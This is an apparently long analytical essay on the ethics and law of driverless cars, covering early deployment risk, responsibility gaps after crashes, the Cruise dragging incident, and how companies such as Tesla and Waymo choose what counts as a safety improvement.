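In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, Templeton describes one small fleet learning to drive more safely and developers then copying its software to millions of cars. This is the strongest form of premise 1 of the argument from improvement, but it also weakens the case for early replacement. If a few cars can learn on behalf of all the others, the others don't have to be on the road in the meantime.

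Machines can't learn from a small share of traffic how they behave when nearly every other car is driverless too. Sparrow and Howard expect large benefits from such traffic. A company can simulate it, and a city could test it by reserving a district for driverless cars, as Hoffman proposed. The test would justify a local rule for a trial period, once the cars were good enough for ordinary streets.

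Early permission has another advantage, which doesn't depend on learning. Templeton assumes that the number of driverless cars will roughly double each year, so starting a year late means finishing about a year late. He estimates that each year of delay causes 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths. But these deaths come from keeping good machines off the road, and a government avoids most of them by letting companies grow as fast as they can find customers. A replacement rule would add only the people who still preferred to drive, and while the machines are worse than people, adding those customers would increase deaths.

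### Who bears the early risk?

Even if early use speeds up learning, lawmakers still have to decide whether it is acceptable to endanger some people now to save more lives later. The philosopher Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai discuss this in the Irish Examiner commentary *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety*, first published by Project Syndicate as *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics*. They write that one could argue for putting driverless cars on city streets now, even if the latest ones are less safe than the average person, because of the lives saved in the long run. They also expect that society may one day slow human drivers down or prohibit them, but only once the machines have been perfected, so their case for early use does not extend to an early ban on human driving.

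Templeton's numbers show why the argument is tempting. Suppose a machine 80 times as dangerous as a human driver kills one person every million miles. Over 100 million miles of testing, it kills 100 people. Its mature successor kills one person every 500 million miles. Over a trillion miles, the successor would kill 2,000 people, while human drivers would kill 12,500. If the reckless testing brought the successor into use a year earlier, it saved far more people than it killed.

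This works only because the terrible machine drives so little. If it drove all 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, as a replacement rule would require, it would kill 3.3 million people. Even a machine 10 percent worse than people would add about 3,900 deaths to the 2024 total if it drove all those miles, and about 39 if it drove 1 percent of them. Templeton's argument therefore supports bold testing, but it counts heavily against forcing everyone to use a machine that still drives worse than they do.

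The people at risk have not agreed to it. Templeton concedes that a car, unlike a drug, can kill someone who never chose to use it. He suggests judging the policy by the risk it creates rather than by the deaths that follow. Few people would kill a hundred strangers to save thousands later, but many might accept slightly more dangerous roads for a short time in exchange for much safer ones. This framing is fair if the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. A young pedestrian in a test city might reasonably accept the trade, but an 85-year-old there bears the risk and may not live to see the benefit. People in cities without test cars get the benefit without the risk.

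The people who benefit may also be a different kind of road user from those who are harmed. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall cites the ethicist Patrick Lin's argument that reducing total deaths could still be wrong if it came at one group's expense, for example if fewer people died in cars but more cyclists were killed. Goodall adds that maximizing lives saved is one of several moral theories, and that a technology has to behave acceptably to win the public's trust.

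Air bags are a useful precedent. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that early designs endangered some occupants, and that engineers improved them after seeing what happened in real crashes. Air bags had killed 320 people by January 2009, while frontal air bags saved an estimated 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Few people would now say that manufacturers should have waited for a perfect design. But most of the people air bags endangered were occupants whom they also protected, unlike a pedestrian near a test car.

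Companies profit from what their cars learn. That doesn't make the risk wrong, but it gives them a reason to call a risk necessary when taking it only saves money. Templeton thinks Uber took a risk of this kind before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, by trying to save money on the people who supervised its cars. By his account, Waymo supervised its cars carefully and caused one minor crash in its first ten million miles, and the supervision probably sped up its learning by recording mistakes. If so, companies could have avoided much of the risk supposedly needed for progress by spending more on supervision.

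Others refuse to count lives in this way. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot, and that the company expects its cars to be in fatal crashes and plans for them. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* replies that the choice between more deaths and fewer is false. The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Streetsblog argues that on real streets, a city can protect a cyclist with a lane that no car can enter. Governments can also require emergency braking and put speed limiters on the cars of the worst offenders.

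Streetsblog is right that lawmakers have more than two options, and this makes it harder to excuse the extra deaths from a machine that is still worse than people. Lawmakers would have to compare the machine with protected lanes and assisted drivers as well as with today's traffic. Streetsblog's argument is less convincing against a machine that is already safer than people, because cities take years to rebuild streets, people die in the meantime, and a city can permit robotaxis while it builds the lanes.

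In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier presents two comparisons between driverless cars and medical trials. A neurosurgeon, whom Ingram identifies as Slotkin in *Self-driving cars are an unambiguous social good*, notes that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. He thinks driverless cars have reached that point. An author of the book *Driving Intelligence* says that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

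The second comparison is weak because, as readers who commented on Schneier's post noticed, patients die in many trials, and what matters is whether more of them die with the treatment than without it. The critic has a stronger case about investigation and oversight, and about consent, since patients in a trial have usually agreed to take part. But neither comparison supports acting early. Slotkin relies on machines that are already better, so he doesn't have to predict improvement. A machine that killed 110 people where human drivers killed 100 would be doing worse than the control group, and doctors don't usually continue a harmful treatment because they expect to improve it.

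### A rule that waits for evidence

Lawmakers can pass a rule now that takes effect only if machines improve as forecast. The ban that Bhargava and Berkey defend is conditional in this way. A statute could, for example, end the sale of human-driven cars five years after a regulator certified that machines had met a published standard. Manufacturers would have time to prepare, and nobody would have to use a machine that still drove worse than a person.

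The standard would need a numerical threshold. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called for a positive balance of risks, which Koopman and Widen explain as machines being no worse than human drivers. That is a low standard for making automated driving compulsory, since the human average includes drunk drivers. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) uses recordings of more than 3,500 drivers to estimate that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver has 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles, 33 percent fewer than the 2,020 for all driving. Both figures include minor bumps, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference between them.

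The public may want machines to be much safer than human drivers. Goodall describes a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China, in which the death rate that half of the respondents would accept was 86 percent lower for machines than for human drivers. Such answers are hard to interpret, because few people can judge how dangerous a given number of deaths per hundred million miles is.

A single number wouldn't be enough to justify a ban on human driving. Koopman imagines machines that cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but whose victims are all children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He would require machines to meet several conditions, including that no identifiable group faces substantially more risk and that the cars obey traffic law. Doing well on one condition couldn't make up for failing another. Under the traffic-law condition, Waymo's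 trouble with school buses might delay a ban even while its injury rate was excellent.

A trigger also has to be hard to meet by luck. Suppose that machines are exactly as dangerous as people, and that a regulator tests them on new data every quarter with a 5 percent chance of passing them by mistake. Over five years, the chance of at least one false pass is 64 percent. Requiring two passes in a row reduces it to under 5 percent. Companies could also improve their results by driving on easy streets, so the data would have to come from the kinds of roads the rule would cover. No regulator could have run such a test on the whole industry at the end of 2025, because only one company had published enough data, according to Scanlon and colleagues.

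Two economics papers study this problem for AI in general, not cars specifically. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, especially when they can reverse the adoption. A permitted fleet fits both findings because it produces evidence from real use and a regulator can stop it within a day. A replacement rule is much harder to reverse once people have sold their cars and stopped learning to drive.

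Requiring people to switch to machines early would also make a developer's decision about whether to stop a less useful signal. Developers often know more than regulators about a technology's dangers and may have reasons to keep quiet. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) analyzes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try a technology under limits, and favors designs that leave the developer as responsive as possible to bad news. If the developer then wants to stop, the regulator can be confident that stopping is right. A company has much less reason to stop when the law requires its customers to buy its product.

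Permission can also depend on evidence. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* argues for rapid deployment, but only of driverless cars from manufacturers that have demonstrated a safety record like Waymo's. A new company would still need a way to build such a record. Its first cars may be less safe than human drivers and much less safe than Waymo's, and where passengers can already take the safer ride, the extra risk to pedestrians is harder to justify than it was when no good machine existed. But if regulators refuse every newcomer, the country may end up with a single supplier. The obvious compromise is to allow newcomers small, supervised fleets. Regulators would then have to rely on expected improvement, but only for a few hundred cars at a time.

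## Who answers for a death, and does correcting the fleet count?

Machines that passed a strict safety test would still kill people. If cars with a fifth of today's human death rate drove every American mile, about 7,900 people a year would die in crashes. After a fatal crash now, police and relatives usually ask first whether the driver was to blame. A robotaxi has no driver, and some philosophers think no person can fairly be blamed for some of its crashes, because a machine made the decision. They call this a responsibility gap.

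### Where the idea comes from

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what they do only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who has control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because people don't expect candles to explode.

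Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design. Engineers may be able to prove that it will do well on average, but Matthias thinks we can't use a statistic to decide who is responsible for a particular failure.

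Sparrow, who later compared human drivers to drunk robots, applied similar reasoning in *Killer Robots* (2007) to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict the decision, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to be fully in control but is too young to answer for what he does. He argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, partly because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

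Neither argument applies easily to robotaxis. Sparrow relies on a principle about war, and he accepts that even in war some deaths are accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, whereas Waymo tests and approves each version of its software before release. Part of his worry remains, because nobody at the company can foresee everything a neural network will do, but people there still decide whether each version is ready and could choose to delay it.

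### Four things people want after a crash

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish blame for wrongdoing, the ability to explain one's actions to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain theirs, and the sense among engineers and others that preventing harm is their job. For a death on the road, it helps to combine the two kinds of explanation and to list compensation separately. People then want four things:

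- **Blame.** If somebody did wrong, a court should say so and punish them.
- **Compensation.** Somebody should pay the victim or the family.
- **Explanation.** The family and the public should learn what happened and why.
- **Prevention.** Somebody should make sure it doesn't happen again.

When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, the same person causes the harm, deserves the blame, pays the damages and goes to jail. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, uses this example to show how robots separate these roles, which usually fall to one person. He thinks lawmakers can solve compensation by making companies pay even when they were not careless or by setting up insurance funds, but blame is harder. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and in proportion to what the offender deserves. If a machine kills someone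 and nobody was reckless or grossly negligent, people will look for a culprit and not find one.

They may then pick the wrong person. Earlier research reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people hold the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes the occupants could not control, partly because they expect the occupants to have foreseen the harm.

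### Passengers, owners and engineers

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether it could be fair to hold the user responsible for a crash. One possible basis is a duty to watch the road and take over in an emergency. They accept this duty as long as people really can prevent crashes that way, but doubt that they can once the cars are good. German cars had about one injury crash every 1.46 million kilometers (about 900,000 miles), so a passenger who rode 12,000 miles a year would have to stay alert for about 75 years to catch one. They argue that if the state blames such a person for inattention, it commits a kind of defamation, because it publicly accuses them of causing a death they had no real chance to prevent.

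Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to make all users of self-driving cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage. They reason that every user imposes about the same risk on others, and the one whose car hits a child has only had worse luck. Manufacturers would keep some liability, because they might stop developing the cars if they had to pay for everything and would have less reason to improve them if they paid for nothing. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous car because the repair cost too much, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say Ford did with the Pinto, should get no protection from liability.

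A tax pays the victims, but Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that it will probably not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Nyholm thinks the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias and Sparrow suppose, because a driverless car doesn't act on its own. He compares it to a child who robs a bank on an adult's orders. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and could step in. In the same way, if a company monitors its cars and updates them until they drive as it thinks they should, the people who make and update the car bear the main responsibility for how it drives.

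Nyholm's argument uses premise 1 of the argument from improvement against the companies. The more easily they can correct a car, the more control they have over it, and the harder it is for them to blame the machine. A company that takes credit for fleet updates can't reasonably deny responsibility for the driving they produce.

Nyholm's argument is more useful for identifying the responsible company than the responsible person. He leaves open how to divide responsibility between a car's owner, who chooses the destination, and its maker, who decides how the car gets there. Dividing it within the company is harder, a problem large organizations created long before machines could learn. One team may have labeled the training images, another written the tests, and a manager approved the release, and each may have done a reasonable job.

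### Correcting a fault without admitting it

A defender of self-driving cars can argue that prevention matters most, and that updating the fleet prevents deaths far better than punishing a driver. A prison sentence stops one bad driver for a while and may deter some others, while an update changes how every car in the fleet behaves. Punishment does help when police enforce the law widely, as sobriety checkpoints show, but many people drive drunk even where the law is well enforced.

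A critic can reply that an update doesn't compensate anyone or explain anything, and that a company can issue one without admitting fault. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016 after which both companies promised improvements but only one accepted any responsibility. In February a Google test car hit a bus in California. Google wrote "We clearly bear some responsibility" and promised to make its software better at predicting what large vehicles would do. In May a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla promised to help its sensors work in strong sunlight, but insisted that the customer is always in control and responsible.

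American law partly encourages this separation. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. The rule exists so that companies won't delay repairs for fear of helping the other side in court. California's state courts admit such evidence in strict product liability cases, where the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The federal rule is good for prevention, but it means that a jury can learn very little about who was at fault from a fleet update alone.

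Blame and compensation also affect whether a company makes the update. Engineers may be able to correct a fault within days, but the company has to want to pay for the work, and lawsuits and bad publicity are two reasons it might. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about individuals: people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. So a defender can't give up on blame just because updates are better at preventing crashes.

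### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

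Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. None of the employees in the meetings mentioned it. They played a video, intending officials to see the dragging for themselves, but a bad internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

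California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

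The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, calling the cars an "unreasonable risk to public safety", as Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) recounts. Days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct their software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. All three payments were for what Cruise had told officials or kept from them, not for the dragging itself.

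The correction itself was valuable. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without it, a similar crash that risked serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If Cruise's cars had grown to 1 percent of American traffic, that would have meant 330 to 3,300 such crashes a year, whereas catching the Nissan's driver would have taken one dangerous person off the road.

But Cruise's robotaxis kept carrying passengers for three weeks with the fault uncorrected, while the DMV lacked the information it needed to decide whether to stop them. Cruise could in principle have corrected the software without telling anyone, but then no outsider could have checked the correction, and Waymo's engineers would have had no reason to test whether their own cars might do the same thing. Preventing a repeat across the industry depends on companies explaining what went wrong, and Cruise,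 which had the recording, also had the most to lose from showing it.

### Lawsuits and traffic tickets

Negligence is one of the two kinds of law that American courts mostly use to decide who pays after a crash. The victim has to show that someone owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury that a reasonable person could have foreseen. This works well against a driver who was looking at a phone, but it is harder to use against a company whose software learned to do something none of its engineers expected. A court could rule that the victim only has to show that the company could have foreseen the kind of mistake, such as misjudging a pedestrian, but the victim would still have to show what a careful engineer would have done about it.

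A product liability claim depends on whether the car was defective. The victim may not have to prove carelessness, but usually needs expert witnesses to explain what was wrong with the design and how the company could have made it safer. Hiring them may be worthwhile after a death, but hardly after a broken wrist. Koopman and Widen have proposed a simpler test, under which the company pays if a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. An injured pedestrian would then have roughly the same claim whether a person or a machine was driving.

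*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that courts treat the car as an object that can't be responsible for anything. They divide the blame among the driver, the company that built the driving system and others in the supply chain. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. If a car had no driver, the company would presumably bear more of the blame.

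Traffic law has been slower to adapt. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't write a ticket, because the state's rules for moving violations were written for human drivers. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let officers give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice carries no automatic fine, but it gives the DMV a record of what the cars are doing, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

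It is less obvious how the DMV should count these notices. A Californian who collects four penalty points in a year can lose their license. Waymo's fleet drives as far in a week as someone driving 12,000 miles a year would in more than 300 years. If the whole fleet counted as one driver, it could lose its license within days even if it drove very well. If each car counted separately, a fault shared by all of them might never give any car four points. A rate of violations per million miles would be fairer, and the DMV needs the fleet's mileage to calculate it.

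### Britain's attempt to divide the work

Britain has gone further in assigning each of these tasks. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, without anyone first having to prove that the software was defective. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the insurer can limit or refuse payment if someone altered the car without authorization or failed to install a required update, and can recover money from whoever was responsible. The owner is therefore mainly responsible for keeping the software up to date and not tampering with it.

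Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person sitting in an approved car that is driving itself will generally not be guilty of offenses that arise from the driving, though a defendant who relies on this immunity has to prove that it applies. A company will answer for how the car drives. The Act makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies or is seriously hurt. Cruise's silence would have been a central offense under a law like this. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

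Much of the Act is not yet in effect. In August 2025 only its general provisions were in force, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025). The part on permits for driverless passenger services followed on May 15, 2026, apart from its civil penalties and some procedural rules, as Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records. The immunity protects nobody until the UK government approves some cars, and in June it was still consulting on the safety principles it will use to do so, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026).

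Companies have not hurried to use the new permits either. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber's first London robotaxis, which run on software from the British company Wayve, have ordinary private-hire licenses. The law therefore requires a human in the driver's seat, and the system for dividing responsibility when a car has no human driver is still untested.

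### How often human drivers answer for a death

The responsibility gap looks less alarming given how often human drivers who kill someone aren't held accountable. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, studied pedestrian deaths in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2007 to 2011. It found that 60 percent of the 238 drivers who were at fault or suspected of a crime faced no criminal charges. Some drivers are never identified. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety counted 2,049 deaths in hit-and-run crashes in the United States in 2016. Seidman and Gaon, who favor a gradual ban on human driving, suggest in *A Future without Human Driving* (2020) that people behave badly at the wheel partly because they are unlikely to be identified and held accountable. A robotaxi company can't disappear after a crash, and its cars record their crashes.

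Some of this leniency is reasonable. A driver who glances away for a second has made a mistake that nearly every driver makes, and as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue, bad luck shouldn't turn it into a grave moral failing. But punishment is already missing from many road deaths, so replacing those drivers with machines would remove little of it. And if fewer deaths have a culprit because fewer people drive drunk, that responsibility gap isn't a loss, since it just means that less wrongdoing took place.

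The gap matters more when somebody did wrong and the organization hides it. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The woman supervising the car, who prosecutors said had been watching a television show on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She may well have deserved it, but Uber had designed the system and decided how to supervise it, and only the most junior person involved was convicted. Taking the person out of the car would remove this convenient defendant without making it easier to prosecute the people who made the larger decisions.

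### When riding is compulsory

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask users to share the cost of crashes because users choose to put other people at risk. Banning human drivers weakens that reason. Someone in a rural area who needs a car to get to work, but isn't allowed to drive, has hardly chosen a self-driving one. If the law also requires owners to install every update, they don't control how the car drives either. They could still pay into a fund, as taxpayers pay for roads, but the state and the manufacturers would be making the decisions that used to justify blaming a driver.

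Lawmakers might defend the rule to a victim's family by pointing to the lives it saves. Patrick Lin points out that machines that cut deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply, much as Templeton does about early testing, that the risk beforehand is what counts. By that measure driverless cars, like seat belts, are in everyone's interest as long as no identifiable group faces more risk than before. This argument may justify the rule even to the families of the 4,000. But it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop, and a government that made the car compulsory should make sure that each family gets an explanation.

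Bhargava and Berkey use vaccination to defend compulsion, but it also offers a precedent for compensation. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a special fund, without requiring proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. A similar fund for driverless cars would be affordable. Paying $5 million for each of the 7,900 deaths in the opening example would cost about $40 billion a year, or 1.2 cents a mile. Someone who traveled 12,000 miles a year would pay $144, not including compensation for injuries.

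Companies would be harder to punish if the law stopped people from driving. The DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road at once because San Franciscans had other ways to get around, including driving themselves. Under a driving ban, suspending a large company for misleading its regulators would strand its customers, and officials might hesitate. Lawmakers would need penalties that hurt executives and shareholders while the cars kept running, and a regulator that could get crash recordings without asking the company for them.

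## Who decides what counts as an improvement?

Even with every crash recording, a regulator would need a standard for judging the driving. Everybody agrees that a car shouldn't drag a pedestrian, but many updates make some things better and others worse. A taxi that waits longer at crosswalks helps pedestrians but delays its passengers and annoys the drivers behind it. Premise 1 of the argument from improvement, that driving machines improve, therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a measure, and the company that writes the updates usually does so.

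### What the software weighs

Value alignment concerns whether a machine does what the people it affects want, or ought to want. These people rarely want the same thing from a car. The passenger wants a quick, smooth trip, the cyclist wants room, the driver behind wants to keep moving, the police want the car to obey the law, and the company needs enough paid trips to make money. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) treats alignment as largely a matter of handling such conflicts, in which no available option satisfies every goal. These conflicts arise on ordinary trips. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons that bear on everyday driving, including both leaving a buffer around vulnerable road users and avoiding caution that disrupts traffic.

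*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) shows how software can express these conflicts in numbers. The program generates many possible paths for the car. For each path and each person nearby, it calculates a risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm, rated from 0 to 1. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. From the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest combined score for risk, lost time and discomfort.

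Somebody has to decide how much each part of the formula's measure of risk counts. The parts are the average risk to everyone involved, how unequal the risks are, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The formula also gives less weight to risks borne by people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways and compares them only by the average risk and the inequality, meaning the difference between the passenger's risk and the cyclist's. A close pass gives the passenger 1 unit of risk and the cyclist 6, so the average is 3.5 and the inequality is 5. A wide pass, partly in the oncoming lane, gives each of them 4, so the average is 4 and the inequality is 0. The car multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results and chooses the pass with the lower total. If the average has a weight of 1 and inequality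 a weight of 0.05, the close pass totals 3.75 and the wide pass 4, so the car passes close. If an engineer raises the weight on inequality to 0.15, the close pass totals 4.25 and the car moves over, even though its ability to see, predict and steer hasn't changed.

Manufacturers have a reason to set such weights in their customers' favor. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter what, and they warn that this could leave weaker road users with more of the risk.

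Speed raises the same problem. Waymo's fleet now drives 4 million miles a week. If its average trip were four miles and an update saved one minute on each, passengers would save about 72,000 hours a month. If the update also injured one more pedestrian a month, people would disagree about whether it was an improvement. Governments make similar trades when they set speed limits, but they do it in public, and voters can remove them from office.

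### Fewer injuries, more injured cyclists

Whether a software update counts as an improvement depends heavily on the measure used. In a hypothetical example, a fleet's cars tend to slow to a crawl behind cyclists, and other drivers hit them from behind. Engineers change the software so the cars pass cyclists sooner and leave them less room. The fleet drives the same distance in the year after the update as in the year before.

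| People injured in a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In cars | 40 | 28 |
| On foot | 12 | 12 |
| On bicycles | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 52 |

Total injuries fall by 13 percent, but injuries to cyclists rise by half. If 1 in 100 injured car occupants and 1 in 20 injured pedestrians and cyclists die, expected deaths rise from 1.4 to 1.48 a year. A company that reports only injury crashes would then report an improvement even though expected deaths had risen, and a company that reports only deaths would need many years of driving to detect so small an increase.

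Comparing the cars with human drivers could hide the change. Waymo researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists, and 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians, than human drivers would have had, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*. If the 8 injured cyclists in the example reflect that 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have injured about 44. After the update, the company could still truthfully say that its cars injure 73 percent fewer cyclists than human drivers do.

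That matters for choosing between the fleet and human drivers, and the cyclists are much better off with the fleet in either year, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have sent the update. Suppose its engineers had an alternative that left cyclists' injuries at 8 and reduced the total only to 57. Compared with the alternative, the update hurts five fewer people overall, but four more cyclists are hurt so that people in cars can be safer. The cyclists get nothing in return and nobody asked them, so the alternative seems fairer, especially if the update also kills more people. Someone who cares only about total injuries will disagree, and crash data can't resolve that disagreement.

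### Tesla's rolling stops

Regressions happen by mistake, but companies also change how their cars drive on purpose. On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent an update to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" system. The update let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, as many people do. Tesla's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions. The driver had to have turned the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the intersection. The car also had to have detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, and no relevant moving cars nearby.

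Drivers could choose a "Chill", "Average" or "Assertive" setting, and Tesla warned that cars on the last one "may perform rolling stops" (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and January 19, 2022, and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla removed the feature with another update. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that it had acted "proactively" and knew of no crashes or injuries.

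Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, with no cars or pedestrians, according to Insurance Journal (2022). NHTSA told Fierce Electronics that the law against selling cars with unreasonably dangerous defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The software had worked as Tesla designed it, so the dispute was about whether Tesla should have designed it to drive that way.

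Musk's defense holds if the car detected everyone near the intersection, but a full stop is useful partly because drivers and cameras sometimes miss people. The feature saved the person in the Tesla a second or two, while a child the cameras had missed would have borne the risk.

Three years later, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", which it said offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA asked for more information and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Regulators can't hold a driver responsible when a car has nobody at the wheel.

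### Waymo's assertive taxis

Waymo has a better argument for changing its style, because an overcautious car causes problems of its own. In 2015 the head of Google's project, Chris Urmson, called its prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had hit them from behind in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. The Autopian's writer describes a friend trapped between two Waymos at a green light because the one in front wouldn't edge through a stream of pedestrians. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that such timidity would lead pedestrians to cross wherever they liked, cyclists to merge without checking, and delivery drivers to double-park in front of robotaxis.

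By mid-2025, people in San Francisco had noticed Waymo's taxis becoming pushier. Some began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Waymo's David Margines said that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and does what other people on the road expect, and that the change had made the cars safer. SFist (2025) reported this claim but had not seen the data behind it.

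In December, Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", and said that passive cars become disruptive. Residents interviewed for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) disagreed about the result. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, was now happy to take one downtown. A Waymo startled Marc Schreiber in a crosswalk by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, and he preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly.

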